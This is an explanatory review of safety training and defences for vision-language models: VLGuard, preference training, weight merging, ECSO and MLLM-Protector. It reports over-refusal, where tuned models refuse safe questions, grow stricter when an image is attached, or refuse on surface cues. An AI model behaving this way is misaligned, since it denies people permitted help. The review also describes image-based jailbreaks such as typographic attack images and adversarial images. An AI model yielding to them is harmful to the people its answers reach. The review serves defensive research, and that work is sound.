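Pi and colleagues started from SafeRLHF, a text dataset in which each malicious question has two model-written answers, labelled harmful or harmless. For each question they made an SD image and an OCR image, as in MM-SafetyBench, and they kept the harmless answers as training targets. They then tuned LLaVA-7B on the resulting set of about 60,000 image-text pairs.

The tuned model was slightly less safe. On MM-SafetyBench, its ASR rose from 61.13% to 65.79% on SD+OCR images and from 61.09% to 63.56% on OCR images. The change varied by category. On SD+OCR images, ASR fell by 6 points for malware but rose by 13 for fraud and 15 for pornography. The model also became much worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 62.0 to 49.2, and its score on MM-Vet, which asks for free-form answers, fell from 30.5 to 19.5.

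Pi and colleagues suggest that images can vary in far more ways than text, so no training set covers enough of that variation. They also argue that VLMs forget visual skills easily because the models learned those skills from relatively little data. Forgetting is consistent with the lower GQA score. The variety of images explains the higher ASR less well, because the training and test images were of the same kinds.

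### VLGuard

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of about 3,000 requests and answers, from 2,000 images that include private photographs, hateful memes and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4 with vision classified each image as harmful or harmless. For a harmful image, it wrote one request and a refusal that explained why. For a harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question and a helpful answer, as well as a request that OpenAI's policies forbid and a refusal.

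One harmless photograph, of a woman watching a musician, comes with an ordinary question about what her expression suggests and a forbidden request for personal details about the people shown. Since the picture is the same in both cases, the model has to use the words to decide whether to refuse. Every image contributes one refusal, so about two thirds of the pairs teach the model to refuse.

Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In post-hoc tuning, they took a trained VLM and tuned it on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from its original training data. This took less than an hour on two GPUs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In mixed tuning, they added VLGuard to the usual instruction data and repeated the last stage of training. VLGuard made up less than half a percent of LLaVA's examples in this mix.

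The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, by keyword matching. Lower is safer, except for XSTest's safe questions.

| Model | AdvBench with added line | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe | FigStep | VLGuard, harmless image and unsafe request | VLGuard, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
| Post-hoc | 13.1 | 6.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
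| Mixed | 10.6 | 4.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Post-hoc | 4.8 | 6.0 | 81.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| Mixed | 5.1 | 4.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 |

Both tuned versions of LLaVA did better than its backbone, Vicuna, on both the safe and unsafe questions in XSTest. The separation measure $d'$ rose from 1.98 to 2.43 with post-hoc tuning and 2.68 with mixed tuning, so the training seems to have done more than move the refusal threshold back. However, it also taught the models stock refusal phrases that keyword matching easily recognises. When Llama Guard classified the responses, mixed tuning reduced failures on XSTest's unsafe questions only from 11% to 8%. Its classifications did confirm the result on FigStep, where failures fell from 88.8% to zero.

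The safety tuning did not worsen performance on ordinary picture questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on two such tests rose from 61.4 to 62.6 with mixed tuning. In a blind comparison using only 30 harmless requests, three people preferred the tuned models' answers between 42% and 55% of the time.

Text-only safety data did not have the same effect. It restored refusals for text but did not stop images from suppressing them. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused all of AdvBench's plain requests but failed on 87% of FigStep. It also answered 85% of VLGuard's unsafe requests about harmless images, even though the harmful request was in the text.

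### The same data with worse side effects

Lee and colleagues also trained their VLM built on Llama 2 Chat on VLGuard, either mixing the dataset into visual instruction tuning or training on it afterwards. The table includes two other methods they tested, preference training and weight merging. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Text-only ASR | ASR with images | Over-refusal on XSTest | Accuracy on image tasks |
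|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM built on Llama 2 Chat | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Merged model | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 61.6 |
| VLM built on Tulu 2 | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Image and text preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Mixing in VLGuard reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) with images to 3.1% but barely improved text-only safety. The image average includes an ASR of 39.5% on SIUO, a benchmark in which the picture and the text can each look harmless but are dangerous together.

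Training on VLGuard afterwards brought both attack success rates back down, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe questions. Llama 2 Chat itself refused nearly as many by the same group's measure, so the retrained model came close to its backbone's behaviour. Over-refusal was a much worse problem in the Vicuna version, which refused 92.8%, compared with 27.3% for Vicuna itself.

Image accuracy fell to 42.3% mostly because of one of the three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Scores on the other two tests fell by 3 and 5 points. MME uses two-choice questions, so random guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, perhaps because it refused, and had not simply lost its ability to understand pictures.

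### Preference training and weight merging

For preference training, Lee and colleagues used Tulu 2, which shares Llama 2's architecture but has had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

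where $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike the method Meta used for Llama 2 Chat, DPO needs no separate reward model.

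Preferences from SafeRLHF, which has no images, made the VLM safer on text but left its ASR with images above 90%. SPA-VL, a preference dataset with images, cut that ASR to 14.0% but almost tripled over-refusal. (The text-only figure of 19.5% for this model may be a mistake, since its scores on the two underlying tests imply about 23%.)

Weight merging combines two finished models by averaging their corresponding weights. Lee and colleagues merged the VLM they had tuned on VLGuard afterwards with a copy of the original VLM that they had trained further on ordinary conversations about images:

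$$\theta = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

If a weight is 1.0 in the safe model and 0.5 in the chat model, it becomes 0.7 in the merged one. Both models started from the same VLM, with weights $\theta_V$, so the formula can also be written as

$$\theta = \theta_V + 0.4\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_V) + 0.6\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_V)$$

Merging therefore keeps 40% of the change that VLGuard made to each weight. The merged model was as safe as the VLGuard model and recovered most of the lost image accuracy, which suggests the full change was larger than necessary. Merging the safe model with the original VLM would show whether the extra chat training helped.

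The results were weaker with Vicuna. Merging reduced over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept both attack success rates near 1%, but image accuracy recovered only from 39.9% to 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before safety tuning. Lee and colleagues also chose the 0.4 ratio using the same safety and accuracy scores they reported, so the main result would probably be somewhat weaker on new tests.

### Why the studies disagree

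Much of the disagreement over VLGuard's side effects is probably due to whether training included the 5,000 ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues describe their later training step as using VLGuard alone. When Zong and colleagues tried that on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 58.4% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 19.2% when they included the ordinary examples. Adding them raised the share of harmless requests in training from about a third to three quarters. Using 5,000 text-only examples instead worked equally well.

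The model trained on VLGuard alone scored 61.6 on Zong and colleagues' picture tests, slightly above the original LLaVA's 61.4, but it refused more than half of the safe questions on XSTest. Good scores on picture questions are therefore weak evidence that safety tuning has not caused over-refusal.

The studies may disagree about text-only safety because they used different tests. Lee and colleagues' average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, where mixing in VLGuard cut the ASR only from 58.1% to 48.6%. On SorryBench, the ASR fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, a larger relative reduction. VLGuard's unsafe requests average less than 14 words and always come with a picture, so a model trained on them may not learn much about resisting elaborate text-only jailbreaks.

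The choice of judge affects the ASR measured before retraining more than the ASR measured afterward. Using keyword matching, Zong and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, used Llama Guard 3 and measured 50.0% for the same model. Both groups measured zero after training on VLGuard.

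Pi and colleagues' training data is a more likely cause of their failure than the benchmark, which cannot explain it alone because Lee and colleagues' mixed training cut the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 96.4% to 0.4%. Pi and colleagues' set contained only malicious questions, so nothing in it helped the model retain its ordinary skills. The target answers were harmless but not necessarily refusals, so the model may have learned to engage with the requests. The questions also seem to have kept their harmful wording, so the model may have learned from the text and ignored the image, which is where MM-SafetyBench puts the harm.

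None of these explanations is certain. When Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on SafeRLHF without images, its ASR on FigStep still fell from 50.0% to 3.6%. InternVL2.5-8B's fell only from 38.8% to 30.6% after the same training. Training on SafeRLHF can therefore teach some models to refuse requests written in images. A poorly chosen learning rate could also have damaged Pi and colleagues' model. Their result shows that safety tuning can fail badly, but it is weak evidence that safety tuning generally fails.

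### Refusals based on surface cues

A model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, such as a request's opening word. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that some opening words in VLGuard appear only in requests paired with refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B with mixed tuning refused 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless requests as written, but 91.8% when they were reworded to begin with such a word. Hiding the word from the model made a refusal less likely, so the word itself seems partly responsible. Superficial rewording also raised the model's ASR on harmful requests from 0.2% to 55%, though the higher figure allows several attempts per request.

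The mixed model also refused 68.7% of the harmless requests from SPA-VL, compared with 14.7% before safety tuning. Its training included hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples, so adding harmless data does not fully prevent over-refusal. This over-refusal does not show up on VLGuard's test set because the harmless requests there resemble the ones in training.

The presence of an image can become another such cue. Ding and colleagues tuned newer models on VLGuard and gave them harmless instructions with and without a blank white image. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 42.2% with the image and 17.6% without it. InternVL2.5-8B refused 48.7% with the image and 38.0% without it. This is direct evidence that safety training with images can make a model stricter whenever an image is attached, which may explain why a blank canvas increased refusals in some newer VLMs.

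Ding and colleagues also used MSSBench, which pairs each harmless-sounding instruction with two pictures, one that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. Before tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B responded correctly in 99.2% of safe situations and 5.0% of dangerous ones. After tuning, the figures were 64.4% and 62.1%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model rejects most images without recognising harmful intent. This goes a little too far. If the model refused a fixed share of requests regardless of the picture, its two scores would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 126.5%. It had learned something about which situations are dangerous, but it also needlessly refused many safe requests.

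Ding and colleagues blame refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". VLGuard's refusals usually include an explanation, but the apology comes first, so the model commits to refusing before it analyses the request. They had a larger VLM write new answers that reason about the danger first and then respond safely. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on these answers scored 61.8 on a test with several images per question, compared with 45.8 after ordinary VLGuard tuning and 62.9 for the original model. ASR on FigStep stayed close to zero. On MSSBench, accuracy rose to 91.2% in safe situations but fell to 23.0% in dangerous ones, so part of the improvement came from refusing less.

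Their own dataset extends this approach to requests that become dangerous only when two images are combined. Only 11% of its 4,500 training examples are ordinary, yet training on it raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on five general benchmarks by 0.83 points. So the form of the safe answers seems to matter, as well as the share of harmless examples.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal examples with machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. One version, RMU, pushes the model's activations for harmful requests towards a random vector and uses ordinary training examples to preserve its other abilities. It cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on VLGuard from 64.3% to 1.3%, and over-refusal on SPA-VL was 18.1%, far below the rate after mixed tuning.

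However, the unlearned model refused only 4.8% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. Irrelevant answers may prevent harm, but they do not restore the backbone's ability to recognise and decline harmful requests. A user also could not tell whether the model had withheld an answer for safety or misunderstood the question.

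## ECSO: replacing the image with a caption

LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses most plainly harmful text requests, so one way to make it safer with images is to convert them to text. Gou and colleagues built ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") on this idea. They are from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab.

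ECSO is a sequence of two to four prompts to the same VLM. It requires no training and does not modify the model's weights or activations, so in principle even a user of a company-hosted model could run it.

### Four prompts to one model

Write $F_\theta$ for the VLM, $v$ for the user's image and $x$ for the user's text. The model first answers in the ordinary way:

$$\tilde y = F_\theta(v, x)$$

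The user does not see this answer yet. A template, $P_{\text{det}}$, puts the request and the answer into a second prompt, which ends with the question "Is the Response harmful, unsafe and unethical?" and calls for a yes or a no:

$$s = F_\theta(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde y))$$

If $s$ is "no", the user receives $\tilde y$ and the procedure stops. If $s$ is "yes", ECSO discards the answer and has the model describe the image with the request in view, which produces the query-aware caption:

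$$c = F_\theta(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x))$$

The last prompt contains the caption and the original request but no image. It instructs the model to answer "in a HARMLESS and ETHICAL way":

$$y = F_\theta(\text{null}, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x))$$

In one of the paper's examples, an OCR image shows the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the text prompt is a request for detailed steps to perform the activity. LLaVA-1.5-7B first explains how to gain access to the target's information. In the second step, it judges that answer harmful. Its caption quotes the phrase, so the final prompt contains the harmful words as text, and the model declines to give hacking instructions.

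When the phrase appeared under a generated picture, LLaVA misread it as "Hack into someone's computer" but still refused. A caption of a harmful request can therefore contain mistakes and still lead to a refusal, as long as it sounds harmful.

Accuracy matters more when the check flags a harmless request by mistake. Suppose a user asks whether the gray elephant in a photograph is in front of the brown one, and the model wrongly judges its own answer harmful. In Gou and colleagues' example, the query-aware caption places the gray elephant in front of the brown one, so the model can still answer "yes" without the picture. When they asked only for a caption, LLaVA described a circus trainer guiding a gray elephant but left out the brown one, and the final answer was incorrectly "no".

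ECSO removes the image only after the model checks its own answer and judges it harmful. Some newer VLMs become stricter when an image is attached, so removing the image from every request could make them less safe. Under ECSO, their refusals should pass this check and reach the user unchanged. Needless refusals should pass too, so ECSO does not reduce over-refusal.

### Whether a model can recognise its own harmful answers

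ECSO only works if a VLM can spot harm in an answer it has just written. To test this, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half safe and half unsafe. The unsafe answers came from VLSafe (264) and three MM-SafetyBench scenarios (236). The safe ones answered ordinary questions from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4 labelled the answers and the researchers checked the labels.

Five VLMs then classified the answers using the prompt from ECSO's second step. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 95.0% right and ShareGPT4V-7B got 96.6%. InternLM-XComposer-7B scored lowest, at 86.9%. Leaving out the image made little difference to accuracy, although the same images had made most of these models refuse far less often.

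Judging the answer also worked better than judging the request. When the models saw only the image and the request, LLaVA's accuracy fell to 75.6% and InternLM-XComposer's to 61.3%. Replacing the image with a caption helped most of the models but never matched the accuracy of checking the answer. Gou and colleagues suggest that harm is more explicit in an answer than in a request or an image. This seems right for MM-SafetyBench, because its wording is deliberately neutral.

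This test was easy, however, because the safe answers were about everyday pictures and the unsafe ones were about crime, hatred and injury. A model could have scored well by flagging every alarming topic. Including harmless answers on alarming topics, such as advice on recognising a scam, would have made the test more informative. Also, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all 1,000 answers, so the other four models were not judging their own.

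### Results on harmful requests

A rise in the harmless rate is hard to compare across models that start at different levels. A more useful measure is the share of originally harmful answers that ECSO repaired. If $H_0$ is the harmless rate without ECSO and $H_1$ the rate with it, both in percent, that share is

$$R = \frac{H_1 - H_0}{100 - H_0}$$

This assumes that ECSO rarely turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. The table gives harmless rates without and with ECSO, followed by $R$ as a percentage in brackets.

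| Model | Self-check accuracy | VLSafe | OCR images | SD+OCR images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.0 | 20.5 → 91.8 (90) | 48.1 → 90.3 (81) | 48.8 → 86.4 (73) |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 96.6 | 16.9 → 93.3 (92) | 47.6 → 89.4 (80) | 47.8 → 85.3 (72) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 92.7 | 65.7 → 95.9 (88) | 58.4 → 87.3 (69) | 52.5 → 83.4 (65) |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 88.5 | 18.8 → 76.8 (71) | 49.9 → 83.3 (67) | 43.9 → 80.6 (65) |
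| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 86.9 | 26.7 → 81.6 (75) | 51.9 → 74.4 (47) | 54.0 → 78.5 (53) |

The starting rates for VLSafe are the final rates minus the published gains. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on OCR and SD+OCR images, the table uses the averages of the eight scenarios instead of the mistaken averages that Gou and colleagues print (31.7 and 32.1). Averaging all 13 scenarios gives 31.3 and 30.9, which don't match the printed figures either, so those could be left over from an earlier version of their table.

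ECSO made every model safer on all three kinds of request. Even on SD images, where 85.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were already harmless, ECSO raised the share to 95.4%. The models that were best at judging LLaVA's answers also tended to repair more of the harmful answers. This makes sense, because ECSO cannot repair a harmful answer that the model judges harmless.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful answers that the model judged safe could account for most of ECSO's remaining failures on VLSafe. The model's judgments were 95% accurate, which means about 50 errors in 1,000 answers. It rarely flags answers to ordinary questions, so nearly all 50 errors were probably harmful answers it missed, or about 10% of the 500 harmful ones. ECSO failed to repair about the same share of harmful answers on VLSafe.

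Results also varied by scenario. With SD+OCR images, ECSO repaired about 90% of LLaVA's harmful answers on illegal activity but only about 21% of those on pornography, where the harmless rate rose from 69.7% to 76.2%. When LLaVA received the pornography questions as text, 88.1% of its answers were harmless. ECSO probably repaired so few of the harmful pornography answers because its check passed most of them, so LLaVA never got to answer those questions without the image.

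### Why ECSO can do better than text alone

Without any image, an average of 81.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were harmless across the eight scenarios. With ECSO, the rate was higher than this text-only rate for all three image types. Gou and colleagues call the text-only rate ECSO's upper bound and attribute the extra safety to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" in ECSO's last prompt.

The wording probably helps, but the text-only rate isn't really an upper bound. ECSO keeps the harmless first answers and replaces only the ones it flags, so a request has two chances to get a harmless answer. With OCR images, 48.1% of LLaVA's first answers were harmless. If the check caught all the others and 81.9% of the replacements were harmless, the final rate would be

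$$48.1 + 0.819 \times 51.9 \approx 90.6$$

That figure assumes no special wording and is almost exactly the 90.3% that ECSO achieved. The calculation is optimistic, since requests that get harmful answers with an image are probably also more likely to get them as text. The safety instruction may make up the difference.

Gou and colleagues tested the instruction separately by adding it to ordinary prompts with images and removing it from ECSO. They conclude that the instruction makes answers safer but does not solve the problem by itself.

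### How much depends on removing the image

ECSO's last step adds a caption and a safety instruction, and removes the image. To isolate the effect of removing the image, Gou and colleagues kept the caption and the instruction but left the image visible. On SD+OCR images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate fell in all eight scenarios, by 1.0 to 26.8 points.

The average drop was about 14 points, which implies a harmless rate of about 72% when the model was given the image, compared with 48.8% without ECSO and 86.4% with the full method. About three fifths of ECSO's improvement therefore remained with the image present. On VLSafe, where the drop was only about 6 points, about nine tenths remained.

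Removing the image clearly makes answers safer, particularly when the harm is in the image. Gou and colleagues call this the key to safer answers, but on these figures the caption and the instruction, applied after a check, account for more of the improvement. The experiment does not test the caption and the instruction separately. The caption probably contributes more on MM-SafetyBench, where it puts the harmful phrase into text, than on VLSafe, where the text is already openly harmful.

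A simpler design would drop the last two steps and send a stock refusal whenever the check flags an answer. Gou and colleagues compared this design with ECSO on three tests of ordinary questions about pictures. LLaVA scored higher with ECSO than with stock refusals on all three, by 1865 to 1847 on MME, 30.6 to 30.0 on MM-Vet, and 64.18 to 63.83 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test.

The full method is slightly more useful because a harmless request that the check flags can still get an answer. But these differences are small, and the comparison does not cover safety. Stock refusals should be at least as safe, since a new answer can still be harmful, and they save two calls to the model. The case for captioning depends on how often the check makes mistakes on real requests, and it would be stronger for a service whose users ask many harmless questions about alarming subjects.

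The query-aware wording of the caption also had a small effect. Gou and colleagues tested it on ShareGPT4V-7B, which flags ordinary questions more often than LLaVA does. Its MMBench score was 66.5 without ECSO, 66.1 with ECSO and 65.8 with ECSO using plain captions. The check flags only about 4% of MMBench questions, so the 0.4-point drop with ECSO is a net loss of about one correct answer for every ten flagged questions. With plain captions, the net loss is about one in six. This experiment, too, measured usefulness but not safety.

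### Harmless requests and the extra time

Gou and colleagues treated every flagged answer on the three ordinary tests as a false alarm. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | mPLUG-Owl2-7B | InternLM-XComposer-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 0.50 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| MMBench | 1.23 | 4.24 | 2.88 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| MM-Vet | 0.46 | 0.46 | 4.59 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

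Because ECSO raised so few false alarms, it barely changed the models' scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMBench score fell from 64.6 to 64.2, and the largest drop for any model was 0.6 points. Some scores rose slightly, which Gou and colleagues attribute to knowledge the model brings up while writing the caption.

However, these tests are unlikely to trigger false alarms. A "yes" to a question about an everyday photograph contains almost nothing for the check to flag. MM-Vet's answers are more open-ended, but it has only 218 questions, so Qwen-VL-Chat's 4.59% is ten questions. None of the three tests focuses on borderline requests, where a cautious check would be expected to raise false alarms.

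InternLM-XComposer had the fewest false alarms and the lowest self-check accuracy. Its accuracy was probably low because it rarely said "yes" when asked whether its answer was harmful, so it missed more harmful answers. A stricter check would catch more of them but also raise the false alarm rate.

ECSO calls the model twice when an answer passes the check and four times when it does not. If the check flags a share $p$ of answers, the average number of calls is

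$$N = 2 + 2p$$

On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B flags 1.23% of its answers, so it averages about 2.02 calls per question. On VLSafe, ECSO repaired answers to about 71% of the requests. The check must have flagged at least that many, so the average is at least 3.4 calls per request.

The self-check takes less time than the other calls because it generates only a yes or a no. *DefenSee* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that ECSO took more than 15 seconds per request, compared with about 5.15 seconds for the same model without a defence. Three full-length generations (the first answer, the caption and the new answer) would take roughly 15 seconds, so those requests probably went through all four steps.

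*ETA* (2024), which also proposes a rival method, found that ECSO added an average of only 0.39 seconds on ordinary picture questions. It attributes the delay to needless captioning and rewriting caused by an inaccurate self-check. If false alarms are as rare as Gou and colleagues found, more of the delay would come from the check itself, which runs on every request. The model must also finish and check its first answer before users see any of it, so a chat service could not display that answer as the model writes it.

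### Training a model on ECSO's answers

A developer could avoid the extra calls by running ECSO once over a set of harmful requests and training the model on the results. Gou and colleagues tried this with the requests and images from VLGuard, replacing GPT-4's answers with LLaVA-1.5-7B's. They kept only the 232 requests whose first answer the check had flagged, each paired with its ECSO answer.

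Training on these pairs alone made LLaVA much worse at ordinary tasks, so Gou and colleagues added 150 examples from the rest of VLGuard, with the model's original answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on 232 VLGuard examples with GPT-4's answers and 200 with the model's own answers. They measured harmless rates on SD+OCR images.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmless rate | Harmless rate with ECSO also running |
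|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 48.8 | 86.4 |
| Trained on ECSO's answers | 81.4 | 90.1 |
| Trained on GPT-4's answers | 73.7 | 89.2 |

The model trained on ECSO's answers kept most of ECSO's safety gain while answering in a single call. On MME, excluding questions about celebrities, it scored 1727.2, almost the same as the original model's 1726.9, while the model trained on GPT-4's answers scored 1679.7. Gou and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own answers disturbs its other abilities less because those answers resemble what it already writes.

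They also conclude that ECSO's answers match or exceed GPT-4's in quality. The evidence for this is limited. The GPT-4 version used 232 of VLGuard's roughly 3,000 examples, so it does not represent training on the full dataset. They don't say whether those 232 were all harmful requests. If the 232 were a random sample, about a third would have been ordinary questions with helpful answers, which would teach the model less about refusing.

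The number of pairs suggests that LLaVA's self-check misses far more harmful answers on VLGuard's varied images than its 95% accuracy on the first test would imply. VLGuard's training set contains about 2,000 requests that a model should refuse, so the check flagged at most 12% of LLaVA's answers to them. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 64.3% for the same model on VLGuard. The two figures come from different judges, and possibly from different parts of the dataset, but the gap is large.

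If so, the extra examples that Gou and colleagues used to preserve ordinary abilities probably included some harmful answers that the check had missed. They found that adding more of these examples made the trained model less safe, and they suggest that the additions reduced the influence of the 232 safe answers. The missed harmful answers could also have contributed.

### When the caption repeats the harm

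ECSO's second and third steps still show the image to the model, so an image designed to manipulate it can affect both the check and the caption. Gou and colleagues give an example in which MiniGPT-4, an earlier VLM, was asked for hate speech against the human race and shown an adversarial image, which attackers had optimised to draw out harmful answers. The caption did not describe the image and was itself hate speech, but the model still refused in the last step.

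The caption for a FigStep image had a milder problem. The image showed a heading about making illegal drugs above three empty list items, and Qwen-VL-Chat's caption filled them in: find a chemistry teacher, learn chemistry, find a lab. The model seems to have begun answering the request because the caption prompt included it. The steps were useless for making drugs, and the model again refused in its final answer. But the last prompt gives the model the caption as hints, so a more capable model could write useful harmful content in the caption and then draw on it in its answer. These are single examples chosen to show ECSO working, so they do not indicate how often such a caption leads to a harmful final answer.

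### What happens when the model has no refusal to restore

The main results cover only the eight clearly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. Gou and colleagues report the other five, which cover political, legal, financial and health questions, in an appendix. ECSO barely helped LLaVA-1.5-7B on these five, raising its average harmless rate with SD+OCR images from 2.2% to 2.5%. With ECSO, the model's average is 86.4% over the eight harmful scenarios but about 54% over all 13. The exact figures for the five scenarios are doubtful because each is the same for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B, which suggests a copying error.

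As with ShiftDC, undoing the image's effect cannot restore refusals that the model rarely gives to text-only prompts. The self-check is probably also responsible. The benchmark counts financial advice as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer, but a model checking its own ordinary advice is unlikely to call it "harmful, unsafe and unethical", so ECSO returns the first answer unchanged.

InternLM-XComposer is a partial exception. Its average harmless rate on SD+OCR images rose from 10.7% to 25.0% across the five scenarios, although only 14.0% of its text-only answers were harmless. On questions about government decisions, the rate rose from 7.4% to 44.3%. The model's text-only behaviour cannot explain this improvement, so the safety instruction may have produced some of it.

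Gou and colleagues say ECSO's main limitation is that it depends on the language model's own safety. Tuning can weaken that safety even when no image is present, so they tried replacing the VLM's tuned language model with the original backbone for the last step. InternLM-XComposer's harmless rate on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose only from 91.8% to 93.3%, and on SD+OCR images it fell slightly, from 86.4% to 85.9%. They did not adopt this version because it requires keeping two language models in memory.

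LLaVA's tuned language model was almost as safe as Vicuna when given a caption and a safety instruction instead of the image. The larger gain for InternLM-XComposer came from changing only the last step, so the self-check did not cause all of its failures on VLSafe.

The researchers left mPLUG-Owl2 out of this experiment because its developers started from the base version of Llama 2, which lacks the safety training of Llama 2 Chat. Yet nearly all of mPLUG-Owl2's answers to VLSafe were harmless when the images were removed, so the model must have learned most of its refusals during later training. With the images included, ECSO corrected about 71% of the model's harmful answers. ECSO can therefore work without a safety-trained backbone, provided that the finished VLM refuses harmful text.

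## MLLM-Protector: a harm detector and a response corrector

ECSO needs a VLM that can recognise its own harmful answers and that refuses harmful requests presented as text. MLLM-Protector uses separate language models for both tasks. Pi and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, designed it after their attempt to retrain LLaVA failed.

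Because the VLM's weights never change, the method cannot cause it to lose its visual skills. Pi and colleagues also want safety standards to be adjustable. For example, a medical service should give advice about sex that a service for children should not, and an operator could swap the detector without changing the VLM. Liu and colleagues argue instead that VLMs should recognise malicious requests themselves.

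### From the first answer to the final one

The VLM $F$ receives an image $v$ and a question $q$ and writes an answer, $a = F(v, q)$, which the user does not see yet. The harm detector $\phi$ reads the answer, without the question or the image, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the answer looks harmless. If the score is below a cut-off $\tau$, the response corrector $C$ (the paper calls it a detoxifier) reads the question and the flagged answer and writes a replacement. The user receives

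$$y = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \phi(a) \ge \tau \\ C(q, a) & \text{if } \phi(a) < \tau \end{cases}$$

Suppose the image shows the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the text asks for the steps of the activity shown. If LLaVA writes out the steps, the detector can recognise the harm from them alone. The corrector receives the neutral question and the hacking instructions, which are enough to infer what the user wanted, and should write a refusal or a harmless alternative. Text-only language models can do both jobs, and the same detector and corrector can work with any VLM.

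The detector adds little delay because it scores the answer in one pass and generates no text. The corrector generates text, but only for flagged answers. The extra memory is a bigger drawback than the delay. Pi and colleagues use a detector with 3 billion parameters and a corrector with 7 billion, which together need about 20 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than LLaVA-7B. ECSO avoids this because it needs no extra model.

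As with ECSO, the user has to wait for the VLM to finish its first answer, though this may be avoidable. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five safety classifiers on complete answers to text prompts. Given only the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance. A detector like MLLM-Protector's might therefore stop many harmful answers early.

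### Training the detector and the corrector

The detector starts as OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Pi and colleagues replace its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on answers $a^i$ with labels $h^i$, where 1 means harmless and 0 means harmful, using binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{det}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\left[h^i \log \phi(a^i) + (1 - h^i)\log\left(1 - \phi(a^i)\right)\right]$$

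Here $N$ is the number of questions, each with one harmless and one harmful answer. For a harmful answer, $h^i = 0$ and only the second term is nonzero. A score of 0.9 for that answer adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the sum, while a score of 0.1 adds about 0.1. Training therefore pushes scores for harmful answers towards 0. The paper describes the score as a measure of harmfulness, but with this loss a higher score indicates a less harmful answer.

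The corrector starts as LLaMA-7B and learns from triplets: a question $q^i$, a harmful answer $a^i_{\text{rej}}$ and a harmless answer $a^i_{\text{acc}}$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{corr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p\left(a^{i,t}_{\text{acc}} \mid a^{i,<t}, a^i_{\text{rej}}, q^i\right)$$

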